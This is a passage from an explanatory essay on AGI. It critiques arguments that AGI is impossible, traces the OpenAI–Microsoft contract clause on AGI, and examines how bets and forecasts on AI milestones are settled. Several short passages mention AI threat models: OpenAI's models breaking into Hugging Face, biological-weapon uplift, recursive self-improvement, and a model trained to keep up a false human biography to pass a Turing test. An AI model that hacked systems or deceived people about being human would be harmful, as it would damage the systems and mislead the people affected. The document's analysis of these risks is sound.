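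Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a humanlike behaviour at random. If 4 out of 16 behaviours are humanlike, it is 25%. She only has to do a bit better than guessing, because the extra term ε(n) can be small as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as n, the complexity of the situations, grows.

van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, which means that the time or data needed grows explosively as n increases. The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true: either some small program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to decide which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable (given standard assumptions in the field).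 The rest of the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and feed her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on fresh strings.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

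Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method, because it would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed nobody can do. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys".

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the strings and labels in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern, including patterns that no human behaviour has. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and a learner can use this. A method could work very well on human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, so there is no contradiction.

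He also shows that the proof would rule out tasks machines can already learn. Only the names of the variables in the mathematics refer to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, and prove that no machine can learn to label them. Machines have been doing this since 2012. The same proof would even show that a machine can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

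Defenders of the theorem could reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as anything in the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts this, because learning becomes easier if the training data include the intermediate steps people write down. Without those steps, the problem may be hard but artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. He doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

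Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the proof as it stands. The only remaining result is that no method can learn everything learnable in principle, which computer scientists already knew.

The behaviour of real systems supports the same conclusion. About 10¹⁴³ different 100-character replies can be written with just 26 letters and a space, and nearly all are gibberish. Language models routinely produce replies a person might have given, so they beat chance at conversation by an enormous margin. Van Rooij and colleagues say that models seem humanlike only in undemanding tests, and that the difficulty appears as situations become more complex. They may be right that more rigorous tests would expose large differences between models and people. But to meet their theorem's standard, a system only has to do slightly better than chance. And the theorem describes how the difficulty grows, so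 it doesn't establish at what level of complexity, if any, learning from human behaviour becomes hopeless.

### Other arguments that it can't be done

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whom Belsunces Gonçalves lists among those who dispute AGI's feasibility, argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain, that nobody can write an adequate mathematical model of such a system, and that a computer can only run what someone can model mathematically. Even if the first two premises are true, AGI is impossible only if a machine has to model the brain in order to match what it does. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov without a model of him. Their argument is much stronger against copying a particular mind than against building a system that reaches similar results in another way.

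The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues from physics that AGI will never happen. Computing takes energy and moving data takes time, so hardware can't keep improving forever, and each further step in capability takes many times more resources than the last. These are good reasons to expect progress to slow at some point, but his conclusion also requires knowing that AGI lies beyond that point, and nobody knows where either of them is. In November 2026, METR was still describing the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. Anyone who expected the limit to be apparent by then was wrong, though this doesn't refute Dettmers.

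Goldfeder and colleagues have a narrower complaint about today's language models. These write their output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and LeCun has argued that their mistakes pile up. If each token has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never is.

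LeCun's formula is right if every mistake is fatal and independent of the others. By METR's strictest scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours, though METR didn't consider that figure robust. If such a task took the model 100,000 tokens, the formula implies that it made a fatal mistake only about once in 144,000 tokens. More likely, models make plenty of mistakes and fix many of them, for example by running their code and reading the error message. Errors do matter, since long tasks are still harder for models than short ones, but they don't accumulate in a way that makes long tasks impossible.

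### Which threat models survive

Most threat models don't depend on the term "AGI", so they would be unaffected if critics are right that it refers to nothing, or to nothing worth tracking. A threat model that begins "once AGI arrives" would have a problem, because nobody could say when it applies. But a threat model about cyberattacks needs a system that can find a flaw in software, exploit it, and string several such steps together, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

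The argument against generality may make some threats look worse. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system needn't be general to be extremely powerful, and they expect the greatest gains to come from specialized systems. If they are right, people worried about biological weapons should watch narrow systems that work on proteins or viruses at least as closely as they watch chatbots.

Majumdar thinks his results undermine the threat model in which AI repeatedly improves itself. He argues that a system can't check whether its successor is AGI, so any scheme that depends on this check is ill-posed. But self-improvement doesn't depend on it, because a company or an AI can keep whichever version does better on a set of research tasks. His more practical result for defenders is that evidence of safe behavior on one mix of tasks doesn't guarantee safe behavior on another.

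Arguments that AGI can't be built are different, because they could rule out particular abilities. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is flawed, but the table shows what its conclusion would rule out if it were true. They apply that conclusion to whole human minds and to broad human capacities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

| Ability in the threat model | Would their conclusion rule it out? | What had happened by late 2026 |
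|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer networks | No. An attack can work without resembling anything a person would do | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face |
| Helping to make a biological weapon | No, if the help is with specific technical steps | OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk |
| Speeding up well-specified AI research | No. A program can score the results | METR researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on such tasks |
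| Replacing human AI researchers entirely | Yes, if this takes human-level reasoning about open-ended problems | Nobody had shown it |
| Impersonating a person for months | Yes. This requires humanlike behaviour in almost any situation | GPT-5 passed as human in 15-minute chats, which is much easier |

The abilities their conclusion doesn't affect are ones where success is easy to define, being humanlike doesn't matter, and there is already some evidence. An argument like Dettmers's would divide the list differently. A limit on computing power might keep AI from replacing researchers, but it can't remove an ability a model has already used.

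Some threat models do depend on breadth. To leave most people without work, AI would have to do many different jobs, so a system that is superb at hacking but useless at everything else would not pose this threat. Even here, the person making the argument can list the jobs instead of using the word "AGI", which would show how many of them AI would have to take over before the harm followed.

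## What happened to the contract that depended on AGI?

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. The companies rewrote this "AGI clause" several times and dropped it in April 2026, about four months before OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI appears never to have invoked it.

### The 2019 licence

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would raise money for computing by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert.

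The contract defined AGI differently from the announcement. Its definition became public in 2026 through an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement used almost exactly the wording of OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most paid work. A system that was a world expert in physics, law and musical composition might meet the announcement's definition but not the contract's, because it couldn't nurse, drive or run a shop.

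The Decoder, an AI news site, describes the clause as letting OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board determined that the company had reached AGI. This gave the decision to the party that would gain from it, at Microsoft's expense. Giving the board this power still made some sense, because it ran a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone.

OpenAI also capped its investors' profits. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that the company expected AGI to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. In an email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

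Microsoft's reasons for accepting the clause are a matter of guesswork. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that it was probably an easy concession at the time. This is consistent with one of GeekWire's documents, in which Microsoft's head of AI research told colleagues in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI.

### The $100 billion test

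By early 2023 Microsoft had agreed to invest about $13 billion, so it had much more to lose. That year the companies signed a new, unpublished agreement. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the agreement contained a financial test for AGI (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under this test, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

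In 2019, the profit cap limited how much investors could take, while the AGI clause limited which technology Microsoft could use. The reported test tied the two together, because OpenAI couldn't reach AGI under the contract until it could pay its investors in full. OpenAI's board apparently kept the power to declare AGI, but could no longer do so before then. This protected Microsoft for a long time, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

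A profit test is attractive because accountants can add up profits without a theory of intelligence. But profits also depend on prices, costs and competitors. A narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions, and three companies with systems that could do almost anyone's job might undercut each other until none made much money.

The contract may have kept narrow products from counting as AGI. According to The Decoder's summary, systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work as well as meet the profit requirement. Even so, a price war could have kept a real AGI from counting by holding down its profits.

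The phrase "ability to generate" also makes the test harder to apply, because it's unclear whether the profits must already have been earned. If they must, the test is easy to check, but a new system can't pass it right away. If expected profits count, OpenAI could declare AGI sooner, but Microsoft could dispute the forecast.

The threshold for AGI may even have been rising automatically. California Insider, reporting on the Musk trial, describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo setting the company's target return at $92 billion. From 2025, the target would grow with inflation and by an extra 20% a year until OpenAI met it. Growth of 20% a year alone turns $92 billion into about $191 billion after four years. If the AGI threshold was tied to what investors were owed, as The Information's wording suggests, it would have roughly doubled in that time without any change in what AI could do.

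### A panel to check the declaration

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, so it couldn't take part in a ruling on AGI. But it could veto changes to OpenAI's structure, which needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by investment. The 2019 deal gave Microsoft 85% of the total. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure. In June 2025, The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Court filings document the veto, but the report of Microsoft's reason for using it comes from unnamed sources.

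The companies settled on 28 October 2025. According to their joint statement (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI. Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. On AGI this is right, because a declaration could no longer cut Microsoft off from the models it would most want.

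Microsoft still had a lot to lose from a ruling that AGI had been reached. Its exclusive rights would end, and it would lose the access to OpenAI's confidential research methods that it would otherwise keep through 2030. OpenAI would also stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, which Reuters put at about 20%. On annual revenue of $50 billion, that share would be $10 billion. Because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, it would have recovered some of this as a shareholder, but it would still have been roughly $73 worse off before tax for every $100 that OpenAI stopped paying.

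OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and the panel could stop it from doing so too early. But the published terms gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to raise the question if OpenAI made no declaration.

They also didn't say what standard the panel would use, and changing who decides doesn't settle what counts as AGI. The two chief executives' views show how far apart reasonable-sounding standards could be. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella preferred to look for 10% annual growth in the world economy. A panel that agreed with Altman could have approved a declaration the same week, while one that agreed with Nadella might have waited decades. Whoever chose the panel's members or wrote its instructions could therefore have decided the outcome before anyone tested a model.

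The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Neither company appears to have published these details later, and it isn't clear that they ever appointed anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. That criticism may be unfair, since the panel could have overruled OpenAI, but outsiders had no way to check its independence.

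Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms led to long legal fights, including one that lasted five years, so the industry moved towards triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Wind speed is a good proxy for damage because strong winds usually cause it, but OpenAI's profits are a much weaker proxy for its models' abilities.

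Reuters' other comparison is with biotech mergers, in which a payment can depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. This is closer to the panel, since experts decide whether to approve the drug. But the agency would rule on the drug even without the merger, while OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to create their panel for a single dispute.

### "Unchanged" in February, gone in April

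On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their agreement still held, and that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft therefore kept its exclusive licence and revenue share, and it still stood to lose the same things if AGI was ruled to have been achieved.

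The statement confirms that the contract contained a definition but doesn't include it. The definition revealed at the Musk trial comes from the 2019 contract, so it may not be the one the panel would have applied in 2026. The statement also shows that the contract was unaffected by Altman's claim on a podcast that OpenAI had built AGI.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. The table compares the published terms before and after.

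| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
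| Sale of OpenAI's products through other clouds | Restricted, with Azure exclusive for direct access to models until AGI | Allowed |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares, panel verifies | Not mentioned |

Under the new terms, a ruling on AGI would no longer affect the licence or the payments. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early, but it got a cap on the total and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence in exchange for payments that a declaration of AGI could not end. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models, a share The Information had put at 20%.

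Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, "as far as I can tell". Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new wording the same way, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called it an "apparent reference" to the clause. They were almost certainly right about the payments, since progress in AI would include reaching AGI. The effect on research methods is less clear, because an AGI ruling could have ended Microsoft's access to them under the October terms, and the April announcement doesn't say whether that was still true.

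The companies said they wanted flexibility and certainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a more specific explanation from The Information: OpenAI planned to offer products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would break their contract. If that is correct, a dispute about cloud computing led to the renegotiation, and the companies dropped the AGI clause along with the rest of the old terms. This explanation doesn't show how much either side still cared about the clause by then, though Microsoft had reportedly wanted to get rid of it for at least ten months.

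### "No longer tied to a contractual trigger"

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a reporter asked Brockman whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this account of the briefing from The New Stack, a technology news site.

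This remark is OpenAI's clearest public confirmation that the clause was gone, and it suggests that the panel had nothing left to do. The account presents it as a remark about the Microsoft agreement, so it may not cover all of OpenAI's contracts. Reuters had cited a report by The Information that some of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

Siegler thinks that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. The timing could mean that OpenAI waited to announce AGI until the word had no legal consequences, but a simpler explanation is that Astra wasn't ready in April.

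Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped sharing its revenue if it declared AGI and the panel agreed. If it had cared only about those payments, it would have declared AGI before April. But a declaration could also have started a fight with its largest outside investor, and the panel might have embarrassed it by disagreeing. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the "AGI era" without having to prove that it had begun.

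## How do bets and forecasts settle whether a milestone was reached?

OpenAI and Microsoft could sign a contract about AGI without publishing what would count as AGI, but people who bet on AI milestones usually have to be more specific because someone eventually has to pay. They write resolution criteria, the rules for settling a bet or forecasting question. For example, they might replace "Will AI understand films?" with "Will one AI system correctly answer 18 of 20 questions about a film released that week, by the end of 2027?" People who disagree about what understanding is can still agree on whether a system did this.

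An adjudicator can apply the criteria of a bet or forecast exactly and still get the wrong answer to the question people cared about, because the criteria test something different. For example, a system might pass a film-comprehension test by taking its 18 answers from leaked reviews, or it might understand films well but be judged to have failed because nobody ran the test.

### Two Metaculus questions

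Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, has two long-running questions about AGI. In both, forecasters predict when somebody will build, test and announce a single AI system that meets four conditions. Four separate programs bundled together do not count.

| What the condition tests | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
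| Knowledge and common sense | 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns | An average of 90%, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large multiple-choice test |
| Technical skill | About 600 out of 800 on the SAT maths section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, on the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a robot |

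The conversation conditions differ in the type of questioning as well as in length. In an adversarial test, the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. The knowledge conditions also differ greatly in difficulty. Most adults can easily answer a Winograd schema, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", but few could score 75% in every subject of a test that includes law and medicine.

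The last row matters most because an AI that did all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot would certainly fail the stronger question's conditions, though it might meet the weaker question's.

The weaker Metaculus question was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized its conditions, which covered chatting, school maths, interpreting pronouns and playing an Atari game, in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). Forecasters then expected AI to meet them in 2036, and Alexander pointed out that this would be easier than reaching full human-level intelligence. Quoting 2036 as the date of AGI would therefore misstate the forecast.

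The stronger question may also be too weak. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, a play-money market on Manifold, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the system that meets the Metaculus question's conditions won't really be AGI. That number means little, because there were so few traders and the market's creator decides the answer by how comfortable he feels calling the system AGI. Still, he reasonably worries that a rigid model could pass all four tests but be unable to develop new abilities of its own.

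### Waiting for the slowest condition

Because a system has to meet every condition, the question resolves when it meets the last one:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Here each T is the date when somebody shows that the system meets a condition. If a model could meet three of the conditions in 2025 but nobody tests the fourth until 2032, the answer is 2032, even if the model would have passed that test in 2025.

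This is a serious problem for the weaker question. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a comparable test and Metaculus would have to accept it. The SAT condition is a worse problem, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. GPT-6 Astra does research-level mathematics and could surely score 600. The limit was sensible in 2020, when it stopped a program from passing by memorisation, but as written it may now exclude the best models, whose ability in maths nobody doubts.

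The stronger question requires a robot demonstration that a software company has little reason to stage. Despite its name, it also doesn't include all the weaker question's conditions. A system could resolve the stronger question by assembling the car and passing the other three tests, while the weaker one stayed open because nobody had tested the system on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2027. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions still showed it and a question about a stronger milestone as open, with medians of August 2028 and October 2032 respectively. The weaker milestone's median moved sixteen months later during a year of rapid progress, mostly because some of the dates forecasters had considered possible passed without the question resolving. The 2025 forecast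 put a 25% chance on the question resolving before 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance on its resolving before June 2030. If a forecaster with those views had learned nothing by late July 2026 except that the question hadn't resolved, her median would have moved to around 2029, based on interpolation between the published dates. The actual median was earlier, so forecasters had become a bit more optimistic.

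The median forecast on Metaculus' stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, barely changed in 2026. A copy of the page from March shows a median of September 2032.

### Kapor and Kurzweil's Turing test

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet is for $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014), and the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers it.

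Turing left out most of the details of his test, so Kurzweil and Kapor had to add them for their bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes a committee of three: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his, and a third member whom those two choose. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge has a two-hour typed conversation with each foil and with the computer, 24 hours in total. Everyone may lie about their life story.

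To pass, the computer has to do two things:

1. At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
2. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The ranking guards against gullible judges. A judge who calls every participant human would let the computer meet the first condition, but she must still rank all four. Jones and Bergen's early experiments did not include a comparison like this.

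The rules also solve the problem that stalls Metaculus's weaker question, because they provide for a final test in 2029 even if no one has shown interest by then. Kapor and Kurzweil can change the rules only if both agree that a rule is inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent.

They did leave one important gap. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't say how many of them the computer has to pass. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of taking the computer for a person. The chance that at least two of three do so is

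3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

If one successful trial out of three is enough, the computer wins about 52% of the time. If it has to succeed in all three, it wins about 1% of the time. These estimates treat the judges as independent and ignore the ranking. The committee writes the detailed procedures, so its decision about how many successes to require could matter more than several years of progress in AI.

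Kurzweil has judged claims more strictly than he needed to. He had bet money that a machine would pass the Turing test, but when Eugene Goostman's makers claimed a pass in 2014, he posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was. He expected a long period of dubious claims. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning his bet.

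If Kurzweil wins the bet, that will be strong evidence that a machine can imitate a person for two hours under expert questioning. His rules describe passing as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, which is a larger claim. They allow the machine to invent a childhood and a job, so a company could pass the test partly by training a model to keep up a convincing false biography.

### Alexander's five pictures

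In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a reader named Vitor $100 that AI would soon get better at compositionality, or putting the parts of a scene together as the prompt describes. Image models at the time would draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Vitor thought fixing this properly was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

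Alexander and his opponent agreed on five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. On 1 June 2025, they would have the best available model draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the blogger Gwern would judge.

Alexander announced victory three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He said Google's Imagen had got three prompts right. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He was lenient about a robot farmer because the bet had never called for a robot.

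Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its paid raters to judge the pictures. Nine approved of the best picture of a cat in a top hat. They split five to five over the llama, since some thought the bell was a globe. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that only the cat clearly passed.

Alexander withdrew the claim and waited. He describes what happened next in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In January 2024, Surge tested newer models and still found him one short, which infuriated people who had bet on the result in a prediction market. Later that year, Alexander scored Google's Imagen 3 at three out of five, while a reader gave it four in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*.

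| Date | Model | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander) or 1 (Surge) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) or 4 (another reader) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander, with Gwern agreeing he had won) |

These criteria are about as concrete as such criteria can be, yet people still disagreed about whether the bells and farmers in the images met them. Even at the end, Gwern had to judge whether a ball was red, and decided that it was after allowing for the yellow tint of the whole picture. The market had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023, but because it depended on Surge's verdict, its traders were partly forecasting how strict Surge would be.

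Alexander's premature claim of victory was also wrong under the bet's terms, which specified a test in June 2025. Waiting made the answer much clearer. His early score of three out of five depended on one doubtful image of a llama, but once the score was five out of five, he could have lost two such disputes and still won.

There is a better objection to the pass mark. One reader of Marcus's blog complained in 2022 that the bar was "set very low", and the allowance of ten attempts supports this. If a model has a chance p of drawing a scene correctly, the chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is

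1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that gets each scene right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing any given prompt and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, which is enough to win the bet. So the bet measured whether a model could ever get these scenes right.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won the bet but disputes whether the result met its spirit. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in a model's training data, and success on five known prompts doesn't show that AI has mastered compositionality. When Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw a line of characters that included a bear with three heads and a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row.

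Alexander had found something similar when he asked GPT-4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, and it couldn't get the picture quite right. Marcus is therefore correct that the bet didn't establish mastery, but the result does count heavily against Vitor, who thought getting such scenes right would take something like human-level AI. New prompts, written on the day and kept private until they were used, would have met most of Marcus's objection without extra work.

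### Did Marcus's lists get harder?

Marcus has offered several bets. In May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus responded in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* by offering him a $100,000 bet at even odds. Musk would win if AI could do three of five things in 2029. Other people added money, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that the pool had grown fivefold and Musk had not responded.

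In December 2024, Brundage accepted a bet from Marcus on a different list. Marcus and Brundage set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight.

| | Offer to Musk (2022) | Bet with Brundage (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Tasks needed | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| On both lists | Follow a film, follow a novel, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, turn written proofs into checkable form | The same four |
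| On one list only | Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Accurate biographies, new video games, legal briefs, Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries |

The second list is clearly harder. A system that could do the four shared tasks would have one more than it needed to win the 2022 bet, but only half of the eight it needed to win the 2024 bet. If it could also do the biographies, video games and legal briefs, it would have seven, and would still need to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, which hardly any human could do.

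In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030. The later deadline explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

Critics had accused Marcus of moving the goalposts long before this. In *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, Erik Hoel asked what a bet with Musk could mean "when the goalposts are being ever moved". His essay is persuasive about Marcus's commentary. Marcus wrote in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences, and Hoel argues that models had since learned to do so. The essay is less persuasive about the bet, because the bet's five tasks and deadline were written down, which stops Marcus from changing them later. Todd's later complaint,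 in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, is about Marcus's successive lists of things that language models get wrong. Publishing new lists is fair as long as Marcus also gives weight to the failures that developers have fixed.

In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus replied, "Whose goal post changed? Not mine." He blamed Shane Legg for the change, because Legg had defined AGI in 2023 as beating typical people at virtually all cognitive tasks. A year earlier, Marcus had defined it as intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and Legg had said he was happy with that definition. Marcus also pointed out that two of his five original tasks had always required expert skill.

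Marcus's reply to the critics of 2022 and 2023 is fair, but he gave it before he wrote the harder list. The prize-winning books and discoveries on that list first appeared in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, which responded to Musk's new prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. They are a reasonable test of that prediction, but Marcus and Brundage then used them in a bet whose result they describe as strong evidence about AGI.

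Brundage helped write the terms of his bet with Marcus and gave him 10 to 1 odds, which makes sense only if Brundage thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. They made the list easier in one respect by leaving out cooking and other physical tasks, and they later softened the maths task. If AI manages seven tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will win, but he shouldn't cite the win as proof that AGI hasn't arrived, because in 2022 he was asking for only three.

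In June 2024 he also changed the earlier offer by requiring a single system to do all three tasks, saying that three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". He was right that this was the point of the bet, but it was a real change to the written terms and would have caused a dispute if Musk had accepted.

Some disagreements don't produce a bet. Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he could find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he also expected Marcus to find them. They disagreed about what the failures would mean, and a bet on whether Marcus could find them wouldn't have settled that.

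### Announcements and expert panels

All these criteria rely mainly on tests or tasks. A prediction market can instead resolve based on whether OpenAI announces by a certain date that it has achieved AGI. This seems easier to settle, because anyone can read an announcement.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it could be to settle a bet on whether "OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI". Traders who bet on yes could point to Brockman's remark at the launch that "we're there". Traders who bet on no could reply that his full sentence, as quoted in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), began "For me personally". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he also said that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI had arrived with "about" this model. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) concluded in *Did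 AGI Arrive Yesterday* that OpenAI had not officially declared AGI.

The "no" side has the better case on that wording, since a company's announcement is more than its president's personal opinion. A market could prevent the argument by requiring a written statement from OpenAI that names a system and calls it AGI. That would make the wording clear, but the market would still measure what OpenAI chooses to say. A company can announce AGI early for publicity, or keep quiet to avoid regulation. OpenAI's launch materials for Astra didn't include a score on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of paid work.

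Another approach is to ask experts. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asks when most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of 80% that this agreement will come before 2100. If it does, the panel's median date is 2050, and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, say 2047.

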